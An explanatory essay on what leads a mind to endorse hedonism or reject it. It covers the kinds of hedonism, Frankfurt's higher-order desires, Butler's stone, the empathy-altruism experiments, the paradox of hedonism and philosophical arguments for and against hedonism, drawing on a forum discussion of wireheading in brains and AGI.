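# Pleasure or Goals Outside Oneself: What Leads a Mind to Endorse Hedonism or Reject It

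## What does it mean to endorse pleasure over goals outside oneself?

Hedonism is a family of theories according to which only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, whether for human motivation, the good life or right action. The word comes from the Greek *hēdonē*, meaning pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* traces the idea back to the Cārvāka, an Indian school that dates from about 600 BCE, and to the followers of Aristippus in Greece. According to the article, hedonism in any form was popular only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and philosophers who discuss it today rarely endorse it. Some people nevertheless hold, on reflection, that how their life feels is all that matters to them, though most say they also care about other things, such as their children, the truth or a cause.

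In 2020, members of an online forum run by Numenta, a company that studies the neocortex in order to build intelligent machines, argued about wireheading. Wireheading means obtaining reward or pleasure by acting directly on the mechanism that produces it, as a rat does when it presses a lever that sends current into its own brain. One member held that any animal able to edit its own brain would addict itself to some easily won reward, and that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a human's, would do the same. Another member disagreed in a post in the thread *AGI and Wireheading*. Given a machine for editing brain connections, this member would not turn pleasure up to infinity, "because I am not a hedonist", and would probably try to become more prosocial, or be too scared to use the machine at all. The member did not know what would make an AGI, or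 a brain, more or less likely to "consciously endorse hedonism, as opposed to having goals outside ...".

The writer was most likely Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whose essay *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* develops the same argument. The post probably dates from August 2020, because on the 24th of that month the member Paul_Lamb split the thread's first eight posts from an older discussion, *Numenta Research Meeting*.

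One reply in *AGI and Wireheading* was that all animals are hedonists, because hedonism simply means pursuing one's own goals. By that definition, a woman who gives up her career to nurse her father is a hedonist if nursing him is her goal. Since everyone would then be a hedonist, the question is only interesting if the word has a narrower meaning, and there are several.

### Four claims that share a name

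Psychological hedonism is the factual claim that all human motivation aims ultimately at one's own pleasure or at relief from displeasure. Philosophers usually understand pleasure broadly here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* counts contentment, relief, tranquility, gratitude and even Schadenfreude as pleasures, alongside ecstasy and enjoyment. Hardly anyone disputes a weak version of the claim, that the desire for pleasure often or always has some influence on behaviour. The strong version, about the ultimate aim of all motivation, is controversial. If it is true, it is true of everyone, including the forum member who denied being a hedonist, so it could not by itself explain why people differ in what they endorse.

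Personal hedonism is the view that, in the end, only the felt quality of my own experience matters to me. It resembles what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Prudential Hedonism, the theory that pleasure alone makes a person's life go better for that person. But someone can accept Prudential Hedonism and reject personal hedonism. A mother may believe that her life goes well for her exactly to the extent that it feels good, and still give up much of that good feeling for her son because she cares about more than her own life. Personal hedonism also differs from hedonistic egoism, the moral theory that each of us ought to do whatever brings us the most net pleasure. Someone who cares only about how their own life feels may have no opinion about what other people ought to do.

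Hedonist axiology is the theory of value that says pleasure is the only thing good in itself and displeasure the only thing bad in itself, whoever feels it. Other things can be good only for what they bring, as money is good for what it buys. For someone who accepts this theory, friendship and knowledge are good in the same way as money, except for whatever pleasure they contain. Jeremy Bentham (1748–1832) combined hedonist axiology with a moral theory, hedonistic utilitarianism, on which the right action is the one that produces the most net happiness for everybody it affects. Bentham also asserted psychological hedonism and put the two claims side by side at the start of his best-known book, which may be one reason readers still conflate them.

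In everyday speech, a hedonist is someone who indulges in pleasures such as sex and drugs with little thought for the consequences. This has little to do with the philosophical claims, since a person can drink too much every weekend without holding any view about what matters in the end. A personal hedonist could also live with great restraint. Bentham's method for comparing pleasures considers how likely an action is to lead to further pleasure or to pain, so a follower of Bentham with an exam coming up would study. Epicurus (c. 341–271 BCE) thought that happiness was the absence of pain, above all mental pain, and advised his followers to stay away from marketplaces so that they would not pick up desires for things they did not need.

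### Whose life, and what about it

The forum question contrasts hedonism with "goals outside oneself". More exactly, an outside goal is something a person wants for its own sake and whose fulfilment depends on more than that person's own experience. We can sort goals by whose life they concern, and by whether they concern only how that life feels or something more.

| | Only how the life feels | Something more |
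|---|---|---|
| **One's own life** | To feel content; to have no pain | To understand the brain, and not merely to feel that one does |
| **Other people's lives** | To make strangers happy | That a daughter's friends really like her |

A personal hedonist can have only the goals in the top left cell for their own sake. All the others are outside goals, even the wish to understand the brain, which is about one's own life but can fail without one noticing. A few goals fit neither row, such as the wish that a beautiful cave stay intact even though nobody will ever visit it, and these are outside goals too.

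It is often hard to tell from behaviour which cell a goal belongs in. Suppose a father is anxious about his daughter while she climbs a mountain. If he wants only peace of mind, a convincing false message that she is down would do as well as a true one. If he wants her to be safe, the false message gives him nothing he wanted. A more drastic test comes from a standard criticism of hedonistic egoism. Defenders of egoism point out that stealing from orphans would make most people feel guilty, so egoists have a reason not to steal. Critics reply that the egoist then has a reason to undergo training that dulls guilt and sympathy, if the training is short and the thefts afterwards are pleasant enough. Somebody who cares about the orphans has a reason to refuse the training that somebody who cares only about avoiding guilt lacks.

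The bottom left cell causes the most confusion. A woman who works to make strangers happy, for example, has a goal that consists entirely of experiences. It is still a goal outside herself, because the experiences are other people's and her work could succeed after her death or in places she never hears from. She may also accept hedonist axiology, and may even do the work because of it, since if pleasure is good whoever feels it, a stranger's pleasure counts as much as her own. But she cannot accept personal hedonism. In the opposite combination, a man might agree that justice and knowledge are good in themselves but find, when he thinks about it, that neither matters to him.

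Brian Tomasik, who writes about the reduction of suffering, puts the contrast as a pair of formulas for what an animal might maximise. The first describes an animal that values only its own happiness:

utility = my happiness

Where parenting matters for survival, he argues, evolution may favour a parent with a longer formula:

utility = my happiness + 0.5 × (happiness of child 1) + 0.5 × (happiness of child 2)

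Suppose an action takes one unit of happiness from a parent and gives one and a half to each of its two children. An animal with the short formula refuses, since it loses one unit and gains nothing. A parent with the long formula goes ahead, since its sum is −1 + 0.75 + 0.75 = 0.5. Every term in that sum is somebody's happiness, so the parent values only experience, but it still has two goals outside itself. Tomasik's fuller version adds a brother at 0.5, a spouse at 0.3 and a best friend at 0.1, so it describes an agent that cares about its family and friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also recognises this form of hedonism about value, which lies between the egoistic form and the form that covers everyone.

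### Having a desire and standing behind it

The forum question was about what would lead a mind to *consciously endorse* hedonism, which takes more than pursuing pleasure. The usual terms for this come from a 1971 paper by the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, and course notes from Pomona College define each of them. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a person's will is the first-order desire that actually moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. Frankfurt illustrates the difference between the last two with a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving to learn what it is like, but does not want to act on it.

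Here, endorsing a desire means both wanting to have it and wanting to act on it. The doctor does not endorse the craving, and neither does Frankfurt's unwilling addict. The addict takes the drug but wishes he did not want it, and he can sensibly say that the force that moves him is not his own. Frankfurt's willing addict, by contrast, is delighted with his condition and would not change it. His wanton addict has never considered whether he wants to want the drug. He may have conflicting desires, but he does not care which one he acts on. Frankfurt also counts all non-human animals and young children, and some adults, as wantons.

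Even if every animal pursues pleasure, it does not follow that any of them endorses hedonism. A wanton who spent his life on pleasure would be a hedonist only in the everyday sense.

Endorsing a desire for pleasure is not enough to make someone a personal hedonist either, since nearly everyone is content to want to feel good. Personal hedonists also hold that nothing else matters to them in the end, which most people reject. The unwilling addict disowns his craving, but that doesn't show whether he is a personal hedonist. He might hate the craving because it is ruining his marriage, and care about the marriage for its own sake. Or he might hate it because the drug makes him miserable six days out of seven, a complaint that a consistent personal hedonist could make. Why a person endorses one desire and disowns another is disputed, and an obvious question about Frankfurt's scheme is why anyone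 should stop at the second order.

### Pleasure, reward and wireheading

Hedonism in all these senses is about pleasure, which a person feels. The forum argument was largely about reward. A reward signal is the quantity that a learning system, brain or machine, uses to adjust what it will want and do. In a computer program it can be a single number in memory, and the definition doesn't require anyone to feel it. One member in *AGI and Wireheading* moved from pleasure to reward by supposing that we might measure happiness as the release of a chemical, in which case drug addicts have found the way to a happy life. Tomasik takes a similar step in his formulas, which define an animal's happiness as the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards discounted. Byrnes is more careful in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*. He writes that people naturally equate the desire for reward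 with hedonism, but he doubts that this is quite right, because feelings of pleasure have a complicated relationship to the signal that the brain learns from.

Byrnes distinguishes two strengths of the desire for reward. A weak wireheading drive is the desire for more reward, other things equal. A strong wireheading drive is the desire for reward and nothing else. Someone with the weak drive, choosing between two evenings that differ only in how pleasant they are, takes the more pleasant one. If that evening also means leaving a sick child alone, other considerations may well outweigh the weak drive. Someone with the strong drive would consider only the reward. Byrnes thinks that almost all humans have the weak drive and lack the strong one. He bases this on common observation and has no measurements to support it, but it fits what most people say about themselves.

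A strong drive doesn't have to look frantic. The forum post describes an imaginary man whose only goal is to understand the brain. He is cold and calculating, but he eats and sleeps well because health serves the goal, and he is kind to his employees because it keeps them from leaving. Some readers may instead picture an obsessive who reads without eating or sleeping and dies within days. A mind that wanted only reward might likewise be patient and, for a long time, hard to tell apart from a mind with other concerns.

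In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick, another American philosopher, devised the best-known way of separating the two kinds of mind. He imagined an experience machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, without knowing you were there, and would seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick asked whether you would plug in for life. The machine supplies a whole apparent life along with the good feeling, whereas a wire in the brain supplies only the feeling.

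A personal hedonist who trusts the machine has no reason to stay out of it, but someone who wants to write a novel does, because they would not actually write one inside it. The woman who works for strangers also has a reason to refuse, even if she believes that pleasure is the only good, because the strangers would get nothing from her time in the machine. Nozick tried to remove reasons like hers by supposing that everyone else could plug in too. Without an assumption like this, a refusal counts against personal hedonism but not against hedonist axiology. Researchers have since surveyed people on versions of the choice, and the answers depend a good deal on how the question is framed.

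The forum thread contains, mostly in passing, five kinds of cause that might lead a mind to endorse or reject hedonism. The first is argument, as the original poster wondered, half joking, whether a book in favour of nihilism could make someone stop caring about their family. The second is temperament, since another member remarked that some people have addictive personalities. The third is learning history, meaning the rewards a brain has received and their order, to which one person who replied added the training that society gives. The fourth is access to pleasure, which may matter separately because people who have only heard about an intense pleasure seldom crave it the way people who have tried it do. The fifth is self-image, the wish to be a certain kind of person, which was the original poster's first thought about what to do with a machine that could edit the brain.

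## Does everyone pursue pleasure in the end?

If psychological hedonism is true, people pursue goals outside themselves only as means to their own pleasure, whether or not they realize it. On this view, a father wants his daughter to come down safely from the mountain because her safety will please him or end his worry, and a scientist wants to understand the brain because understanding feels good. People would still differ in where they look for pleasure, but anyone who rejected personal hedonism would be wrong about their own motives, and there would be little left to explain except why they made that mistake.

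### The case for it

One argument is that pleasure plainly motivates us some of the time, that with a little ingenuity we can describe every other case the same way, and that a theory with one kind of motive is simpler than a theory with dozens. But simplicity is only one merit of a theory, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, we could use the same method to "show" that people do everything in order to survive, or to improve themselves. The premises of another argument are that each of us always pursues our own good and that each of us takes our own good to be pleasure. The second premise implies that people who think they reject hedonism about their own good are mistaken about their own views, which is close to what the argument was supposed to establish.

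Obvious counterexamples include a soldier who chooses a painful death to save her comrades. A hedonist can answer that she expected a joyful afterlife, or at least a moment of pleasure in her own heroism. Perhaps she did, but the mere possibility gives us no reason to believe it.

Defenders of psychological hedonism do better if they admit that people want esteem, knowledge and revenge, and make a claim only about why people want these things. A desire is basic if a person wants something regardless of what else they think it might lead to. Psychological hedonism then becomes the claim that every basic desire is a desire for one's own pleasure. On this view, a woman can want fame, but she wouldn't want it if she didn't expect to enjoy it.

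We usually feel pleased when we get what we want, and this persuades many people that everyone pursues pleasure in the end. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, reports that people often tell him the explanation must be that pleasure is what we basically want, so that we generally desire only things we expect to enjoy.

### Butler's stone

The classic reply comes from the English clergyman Joseph Butler. His sermon *Upon the Love of Our Neighbour* (1726) distinguishes self-love, the general desire for one's own happiness, from "particular affections" for external things such as food, honour or another person's good. Butler argued that much of our pleasure depends on our already having these affections. Someone with no more appetite for food than for a stone would enjoy eating the food no more than swallowing the stone. So the appetite must be for the food itself and not for the pleasure of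 eating it.

Butler also argued against the kind of claim made by the forum member who called all animals hedonists. If a desire counted as self-love merely because it is a man's own, a man who ruins himself for revenge would be acting from self-love, and we would need new words to distinguish him from a man who coolly calculates his own advantage.

The American philosopher Elliott Sober, however, pointed out a gap in the stone argument when it is used against the claim about basic desires. Suppose a friend tells you that you would love birdwatching. You trust her, so you expect to enjoy it, and you begin to want to see a bittern. Weeks later you see one and feel delighted. Butler is right that the delight depended on the desire, since someone with no interest in birds would have noticed a brown heron and walked on. But the desire itself came from an expectation of pleasure, as the hedonist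 says. Butler showed only that the desire comes before the pleasure, when he needed to show that it also comes before the expectation of pleasure.

Lord Kames, a Scottish judge, tried to close this gap in 1751 by arguing that nobody can expect pleasure from a kind deed until they want to do it, because without the desire there would be no pleasure to expect. Tilley shows that this doesn't follow. People can expect to enjoy a deed before they want to do it, because a friend says they will or because it resembles things they have enjoyed before.

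On Butler's premise, the bittern pleased you because you wanted to see it. If so, satisfied desires will tend to please us whatever first caused them. Getting what we want would usually feel good even if half our desires had origins unrelated to pleasure. So the fact that it usually feels good isn't evidence for psychological hedonism, although this doesn't refute the theory either. Tilley doesn't defend the premise, and it can hold only for some pleasures, since a cool breeze may please someone who hadn't been wanting one.

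### Elaine and the easy escape

A desire for something other than one's own pleasure would refute psychological hedonism, provided it didn't arise from expecting pleasure. The social psychologist Daniel Batson looked for such a desire in people who help strangers. His empathy-altruism hypothesis is that empathic concern (feelings such as compassion and tenderness towards someone in need) makes us want that person's welfare for its own sake. The rival egoistic explanation is that watching others suffer is unpleasant, and we help to stop feeling bad.

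Both hypotheses predict that people who are more upset by someone's suffering will help more. Their predictions differ when people can stop feeling bad more easily by leaving. In *Is Empathic Emotion a Source of Altruistic Motivation?* (1981), Batson, Duncan and colleagues had 44 female students watch a young woman called Elaine, who they thought was receiving electric shocks in another room. Elaine reacted badly, and the experimenter asked each observer whether she would take Elaine's place. The researchers varied empathy by showing each observer a questionnaire beforehand on which Elaine's values and interests looked either much like the observer's own or quite different. They varied the ease of escape by telling half of the observers that they would watch only the first two trials and the other half that they would watch all of them.

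If observers help only to relieve their own discomfort, an easy escape should reduce helping in both columns of the table below. If empathy makes them want Elaine to be better off, an easy escape should reduce helping only in the left column, because going home doesn't help Elaine.

| Share who offered to take the shocks | Elaine seemed different | Elaine seemed similar |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy escape** | 18% | 91% |
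| **Difficult escape** | 64% | 82% |

The results fit Batson's prediction, but each group had only 11 students, so 18% is two people. Also, observers could stop watching Elaine by leaving, but they might still feel guilty on the way home, and they might offer to help because they foresee that guilt.

Over the next decade, Batson and others tested whether people who feel empathy help to avoid social disapproval, guilt, shame or sadness, or to share in the other person's joy. Each time, they reported that the egoistic motive did not account for the helping. In *Reinterpreting the Empathy-Altruism Relationship*, Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) acknowledged that even champions of egoism had found the evidence credible, but objected that these studies had removed one selfish motive at a time, each in a different situation. One experiment could exclude guilt and a later one sadness without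 either excluding both.

Their own rival explanation for helping was oneness, the sense that another person is partly oneself. Ninety students each described a near stranger, acquaintance, good friend or family member of their own sex. They then imagined that this person had just been evicted and chose one of seven levels of help, which ranged from doing nothing, to giving the person an apartment guide, to offering a place to stay. They also rated their sadness, distress, empathic concern and oneness. In this study and two more, empathic concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers took oneness into account. Members of the same group went further in *Does empathy lead to anything more than superficial helping* (1997), concluding that empathy by itself leads to superficial helping at best.

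The oneness results may well count against the claim that helpers are selfless, but they give much less support to psychological hedonism. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* describes the merging view, on which a person helps out of concern for her own welfare, which has come to include the other person's. Suppose a student feels her brother's eviction as partly her own misfortune. She wants him to have somewhere to live, which is an outside goal whether or not we call it selfish.

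More recent work has weakened a different part of the evidence. In *Does empathy promote helping by activating altruistic motivation*, McCauley, McAuliffe and McCullough (2024) repeated a 1986 experiment on social disapproval with 280 undergraduates. They varied whether students took the perspective of a lonely stranger and whether students believed their decision to help would stay anonymous. Neither manipulation significantly changed how much the students helped, though students who felt more empathy did help more. Perspective-taking may also be a poor way to manipulate empathy. *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering*, a meta-analysis by McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), found that telling people to imagine a sufferer's point of view does not reliably make them more concerned than people who receive no instructions. This finding does not directly apply to the 1981 experiment,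 which used similarity instead. But much of the later case for altruism now depends on a correlation between empathy and helping, which could arise simply because kind people tend to feel more empathy and also help more.

### Can a hedonist always find another reward?

Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson doubted that experiments of this kind could settle the matter. According to Brunero's *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations* (2002), their book *Unto Others* (1998) argued that for any act of helping, one can invent an "internal reward", a psychological benefit that the helper gets from it. If she wasn't trying to avoid guilt, perhaps she wanted a feeling of satisfaction. Batson answered in *Unto Others: A Service... and a Disservice* (2000) that Sober and Wilson had offered only explanations that experiments had already excluded, and that no plausible egoistic explanation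 was left. Batson's demand for a specific rival explanation seems fair, since the possibility of another reward is not evidence that anyone is seeking it. But his reply depends on the experiments, and the recent replication is a reason to be less sure of them.

Sober and Wilson did not accept psychological hedonism, and they thought evolution gave a better reason to reject it. A parent who looks after a child only to relieve its own distress will protect the child only as long as the parent reliably feels distress when the child is in danger and expects helping to bring relief. A parent who also wants the child to be well for the child's sake has a second motive when the first one fails, so natural selection would tend to favour animals with both. This is plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with Sober and Wilson's other claim. If a hedonist can match anything an altruist does, as the stories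 about internal rewards suggest, then a hedonistic parent could look after its child just as well, and natural selection would not favour one kind of parent over the other.

### Things that are worth the misery

Nomy Arpaly, a philosopher at Brown University, encounters psychological hedonism among her introductory students every year, and thinks the search for exceptions should extend beyond heroic altruism. People also want to see their team win, see their enemies fail, or build the world's biggest ball of twine. In *Desire and Meaning in Life*, she calls a person's overall sum of pleasure and displeasure their Pleasure Balance, and describes three people who let theirs get worse for the sake of something else. Joseba runs ultramarathons, is often in severe pain, and wins a race every few years. Phirose has raised children and believes, from experience and from the research, that parents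 are no happier than other people, but in another life he would have children again. Marcia followed the Boston Red Sox through decades of heartbreak and declared that it had all been worth it when they finally won the World Series.

Arpaly's students reply that the joys must have outweighed the pain. She answers that the brain can produce only so much pleasure at once, so a few months of delight can't make up for many years of displeasure, and that anyone who took up such a pursuit for the ecstasy would have given up in disappointment long ago. She offers no measurements, and a hedonist could add that Marcia would be even more miserable if she tried to stop caring. That might be true of a fan who can't help herself, but it is a poor explanation of Phirose, who compares two whole lives and prefers the one he believes contains less pleasure. A hedonist has to say that he is wrong about which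 life he would choose, or that he secretly expects the children to make him happier.

She sets aside people who make themselves miserable through habit, self-deception or weak self-control, because they may not want anything more than they want pleasure. Someone who buys a beautiful suit and then has to skimp on meals for weeks may have failed to think ahead, or may want good clothes that much, and an observer can't easily tell which.

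Arpaly can also explain why hedonism looks so convincing. A Red Sox victory pleases Marcia only because she already wants the team to win, as Butler would have said. Once she notices the pleasure, she comes to want that too. She then has two motives for hoping that they win on Saturday, and someone who notices only her desire for pleasure will take her for a hedonist. Getting what we want also doesn't always please us. Most people with running water want to keep it but no longer enjoy having it. Someone who wants money may feel nothing on getting a loan at 3.4% instead of 3.5%, even though a cheque for much less than the saving would have delighted her. People can even want things they do not like, and learning from reward can make them want things other than reward, which makes a single ultimate aim even less likely. No one has strictly refuted psychological hedonism, but there is little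 reason to believe it.

### The paradox of hedonism

A person who can want other things might still decide to live for pleasure alone, but this may be a poor way to get it. John Stuart Mill, whose father raised him on Bentham's doctrines, describes in his *Autobiography* (1873) how at twenty he asked himself whether he would be happy if every reform he hoped for came about at once. He had to answer no, and fell into a long depression. Afterwards he still believed that happiness was the purpose of life, but he thought that people reach it only by fixing their minds on something else, such as the happiness of others or an art pursued for its own sake. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), called it the fundamental paradox of hedonism that the impulse towards pleasure defeats its own aim if it is too dominant. He thought this applied mainly to the pleasures of activity, such as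 games and study, and much less to passive ones. He regarded it as a practical difficulty that a sensible hedonist could avoid by forgetting about pleasure for a while.

The paradox of hedonism can refer to two ideas. The first is about attention. A man who keeps asking whether he is enjoying the concert stops hearing the music. The second is about what a person wants. Butler argued in his sermon that happiness consists in satisfying particular desires, so a man whose self-love left no room for them could not be happy. Dietz uses this second sense in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, defining the paradox as the idea that desiring only pleasure for its own sake can prevent one from getting it. A hedonist whose trouble is attention may only need to think about something else for an evening, but one who lacks other desires has to acquire some.

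Experiments have mostly tested the first idea. In *The pursuit and assessment of happiness may be self-defeating* (2003), Schooler, Ariely and Loewenstein played people Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring*, which is neither clearly pleasant nor clearly unpleasant. Listeners who monitored their happiness or tried to make themselves as happy as possible felt less happy than those who just listened. The researchers also surveyed people before and after New Year's Eve 1999. Those who had expected the most from the night and put the most into it tended to be the most disappointed. But the survey can't separate the effect of trying from the effect of high hopes, which are easier to disappoint.

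The psychologist Iris Mauss and colleagues found something similar in 2011. Participants who had read an article praising happiness took less pleasure in a happy film than a control group did, apparently because they felt disappointed in their reaction. The article did not change reactions to a sad film. In later work, people who valued happiness more also reported more loneliness in diaries they kept for two weeks. An experiment that led people to value happiness also made them lonelier, as measured by their own reports and their levels of the hormone progesterone.

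In Ferguson and Sheldon's *Trying to Be Happier Really Can Work* (2013), people listened to cheerful music, and those who tried to improve their mood ended up happier than those who only listened. This result is hard to reconcile with the experiment in which a happy film disappointed people. Perhaps the article raised the standard by which people judged their feelings, whereas Ferguson and Sheldon's instruction gave people something to do. None of these experiments tests Butler's idea, because all the participants still wanted many things besides pleasure.

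### The hedonist who learns to care

The American philosopher Peter Railton took the paradox as practical advice. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984), he described a sophisticated hedonist, who aims to lead the happiest life available to him but does not choose each action by asking how much pleasure it will bring. Friendship and absorbing work bring the most pleasure when one cares about them for themselves, so the sophisticated hedonist lets himself care about them in that way. He may do many things for their own sake, or for other people's, but he still would not live this way if it were incompatible with leading the happiest life he could.

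Railton compares him to a tennis player who is so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach advises him to devote himself to the game. He follows the advice, comes to love tennis for itself, and wins more often, though he would have dropped the plan if it had not worked. Railton sees no self-deception in this, since the player can love the game while admitting that he wants to win. Railton's main concern is a parallel figure in ethics, the sophisticated consequentialist. *The Alienation Objection* explains that this person is committed to a life with the best consequences but is not especially concerned to think like a consequentialist.

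*The tennis players paradox* (2010), a blog post on Railton's example, argues that such a person no longer has only one final goal. The player used to want only to win. To win more, he came to want the other pleasures of tennis as well.

Suppose a lonely man joins a choir because he has read that singing with others makes people happy. After a year, he wants the choir to sing well even on a night when he is ill at home and will never hear the recording. This is a goal outside himself, and he did not have to calculate anything to want it. But if someone asks why he lets himself care so much about a choir, he answers that it makes him happy. In Frankfurt's terms, he has a first-order desire for the choir's success, and he endorses that desire because of what it does for him. So he can still be a personal hedonist about what matters in the end, even though much of what he does from day to day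 is not for the sake of pleasure.

The difference would show if choir rehearsals turned bitter and he could easily find a more cheerful hobby. If he leaves and regrets only the lost pleasure, pleasure was his one final goal. If he stays because the choir needs a tenor, he has acquired a second final goal and no longer meets Railton's condition. He may not know beforehand which he would do. He could keep checking whether the choir still makes him happy, but the music experiment suggests that checking would reduce his enjoyment. If he checks rarely, he may be so attached by the time rehearsals turn bitter that he no longer wants to leave, so a hedonist can stop being one by pursuing pleasure sensibly.

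## What arguments lead thoughtful people to accept or reject hedonism?

If people can want things other than pleasure, human nature does not make hedonism inevitable, and those who accept it on reflection must have some other reason. Philosophers have offered several arguments for it, most of which support hedonist axiology or Prudential Hedonism, but neither view easily justifies devoting one's life to one's own pleasure.

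Only a minority of philosophers accept the conclusion. In 2020, PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, asked professional philosophers which theory of well-being they favoured. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give these shares for the 967 who answered:

| Theory of what makes a life go well | Accept or lean towards it |
|---|---|
| Objective list: some things, such as knowledge, are good for us whether or not we want them | 53.2% |
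| Desire satisfaction: getting what we want | 18.6% |
| Hedonism or experientialism: only experience counts | 12.7% |
| Other answers | 24.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents could choose more than one theory. The share of strict hedonists is probably smaller than the figure in the third row, since someone can think that only experiences matter and still value more in them than pleasantness.

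Philosophers also reported in the survey whether they would enter Nozick's experience machine. Of the 1,642 who answered, 13.3% would and 76.9% would not. This question comes closer to personal hedonism because it is about what people would do, although why they refuse is a separate question. Fewer than a quarter of the philosophers invited completed the survey.

### Lemon yellow

In *The epistemic argument for hedonism*, Sinhababu concedes that hedonism is counterintuitive but argues that we should stop trusting our moral intuitions. He reasons that at least one side is wrong in any moral disagreement, and people disagree about morality so widely that a vast number of moral beliefs must be false. When error about a subject is that common, we should keep only the beliefs that come from a reliable process. The ordinary ways of forming moral beliefs produced these errors, so he concludes that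 they are unreliable and that, unless we find a reliable one, we should give up our moral beliefs altogether.

In one of Sinhababu's examples, from the end of the *Odyssey*, Telemachus hangs twelve servant women for being insolent and sleeping with his mother's suitors, and nobody in the poem thinks the killings need avenging. A modern reader is horrified, but may still wonder why her own moral beliefs should be free of error. Sinhababu compares her to someone who has never seen his own appendix but infers that he has one because other people turned out to have them.

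He makes an exception for phenomenal introspection, which means attending to an experience to learn what it is like. Someone looking at a lemon can notice that the experience of yellow is bright, and someone enjoying a meal can notice in the same way that the experience is good. His later essay, *Naturalistic Arguments for Ethical Hedonism*, compares this to Galileo's use of the telescope. The telescope was accurate about distant things on earth, which was a reason to trust it about the moons of Jupiter. Introspection is likewise accurate about how loud a sound seems, which is a reason to trust it about pleasure. He thinks people who believe sexual pleasure is bad are not a counterexample, because their belief comes from guilt or disgust rather than from attending to the pleasure.

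This argument for hedonism is weakest where it moves from how pleasure feels to what it is worth. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Against meta-ethical hedonism* that a nihilist, who thinks nothing matters, can agree that pleasure feels good and that he can't be wrong about how it feels. He can still ask why anyone should bring more of it about. We can tell that yellow is bright by looking, because brightness is part of how yellow looks. But the nihilist and the hedonist disagree about whether the worth of pleasure is part of how it feels.

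Sinhababu answers by proposing that to call an event good is to say that feelings such as hope and delight represent it accurately. He thinks these feelings represent things by resembling them, as your sadness for a sad friend accurately represents hers. Hope and delight are pleasant, so pleasure is what they represent accurately, and pleasure is therefore good. This would close the gap, but it relies on a theory of how feelings represent the world, which nobody learns by introspection. People who distrust their moral intuitions have no obvious reason to trust this theory more.

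Hedonists also disagree about what introspection finds. Fred Feldman, who defends hedonism, thinks that pleasure is fundamentally an attitude and that pleasures have almost nothing in common as feelings. Sinhababu replies that there would then be a different kind of goodness for each kind of pleasant feeling. In *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp also found no shared feeling, and proposed that an experience is pleasant if the person having it wants it because of how it feels. According to Sinhababu, Crisp had come to think by 2006 that pleasures do share the quality of feeling good. Since a careful philosopher can change his mind about this, introspection may be less reliable for pleasure than for lemons.

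### Good by definition

The American philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette goes further and makes goodness part of the feeling by definition. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, she imagines a scientist listing every quality of human experience. After the colours, sounds and smells, two qualities remain, which can be described only as good and bad. According to Rawlette, the first is what we mean by "good in itself". A creature that had never felt anything pleasant or unpleasant might still pursue some things and avoid others, but it would have no idea what it means for something to be worth pursuing.

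The English philosopher G. E. Moore raised the standard objection to definitions like this in 1903. "Is pleasure pleasant?" is a silly question, but "Is pleasure good?" seems a real one, so "pleasant" and "good" can't mean the same thing. Rawlette replies that "good" has several senses. We can sensibly ask whether a torturer's pleasure is good, because enjoying other people's pain is one of the worst traits anyone can have. But if the torturer's pleasure feels as good as that of someone nursing an injured bird, it is just as good considered purely as a feeling. She thinks it makes no sense to say that a pleasant feeling is bad in itself in every way.

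Rawlette also offers evidence that badness is something we feel and not only a tendency to avoid things. Patients on morphine sometimes report that they still have the sensation of pain but no longer mind it. A doctor named Paul Brand made gloves and socks with pressure sensors for people whom leprosy had left unable to feel pain in their hands and feet. The sensors warned them when they were injuring themselves, but they carried on. Brand's team then tried a system that caused real pain in a part of the body that could still feel it, and the patients switched it off. She concludes that the brain needs a signal that is both felt and motivating.

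Brand's experience suggests that pain moves people to act in a way that a mere warning does not. But a nihilist could accept this, because it concerns what gets patients to act, not what anyone ought to do. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the argument as a whole. We may learn how pleasure feels through introspection, but we can't learn from it that "good" means feeling that way, and the hedonism comes from that definition.

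He asks us to imagine a physicist, Phoebe, who has signed a statement forbidding anyone to put her in an experience machine. Her neighbour drugs her and puts her in one anyway because she will be happier there. An onlooker is convinced that this is wrong, however much pleasure it gives her, and is also convinced that a hot bath is good. A hedonist has to explain why the second conviction is more trustworthy than the first. Being able to inspect the feeling of the bath directly explains how someone knows what it feels like, but not how they know it is good.

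Sinhababu and Rawlette both conclude that everyone's pleasure counts, so their arguments, even if they work, do not lead to personal hedonism. Sinhababu says that if my experience is good, exactly the same experience must be good when someone else has it. Rawlette adds that when she is in pain, her pain seems to give anyone who can help a reason to do so. She also doubts that any deep fact ties me more closely to my own future pleasures than to other people's. Someone who acted on these arguments might have to give up much of their own pleasure.

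### Explaining the rivals away

Other hedonists try to cast doubt on the value of everything besides pleasure. Crisp suggests that we value accomplishment because hunter-gatherers who achieved more received more food and esteem, and children absorb the values of those around them. Some cultures seem to have had little interest in individual achievement, whereas all humans have sought pleasure and avoided pain. Sinhababu argues that evolution favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true. But it favoured accurate introspection, because an animal that misjudged its own experiences would also misjudge its surroundings.

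But evolution also explains why we pursue pleasure. Lukas Gloor, who defends moral anti-realism (the view that there are no objective moral facts), considers the idea that pleasure is our true goal because evolution built us to seek rewarding experiences. He points out that natural selection can also be described as having "built" us to reproduce, or as having produced people who think of themselves as caring about their families or the mysteries of the universe. A hedonist has to explain why pleasure, rather than reproduction or these other concerns, is our true goal. Crisp's appeal to what all humans seek has a similar problem, since love for one's children is also found across cultures.

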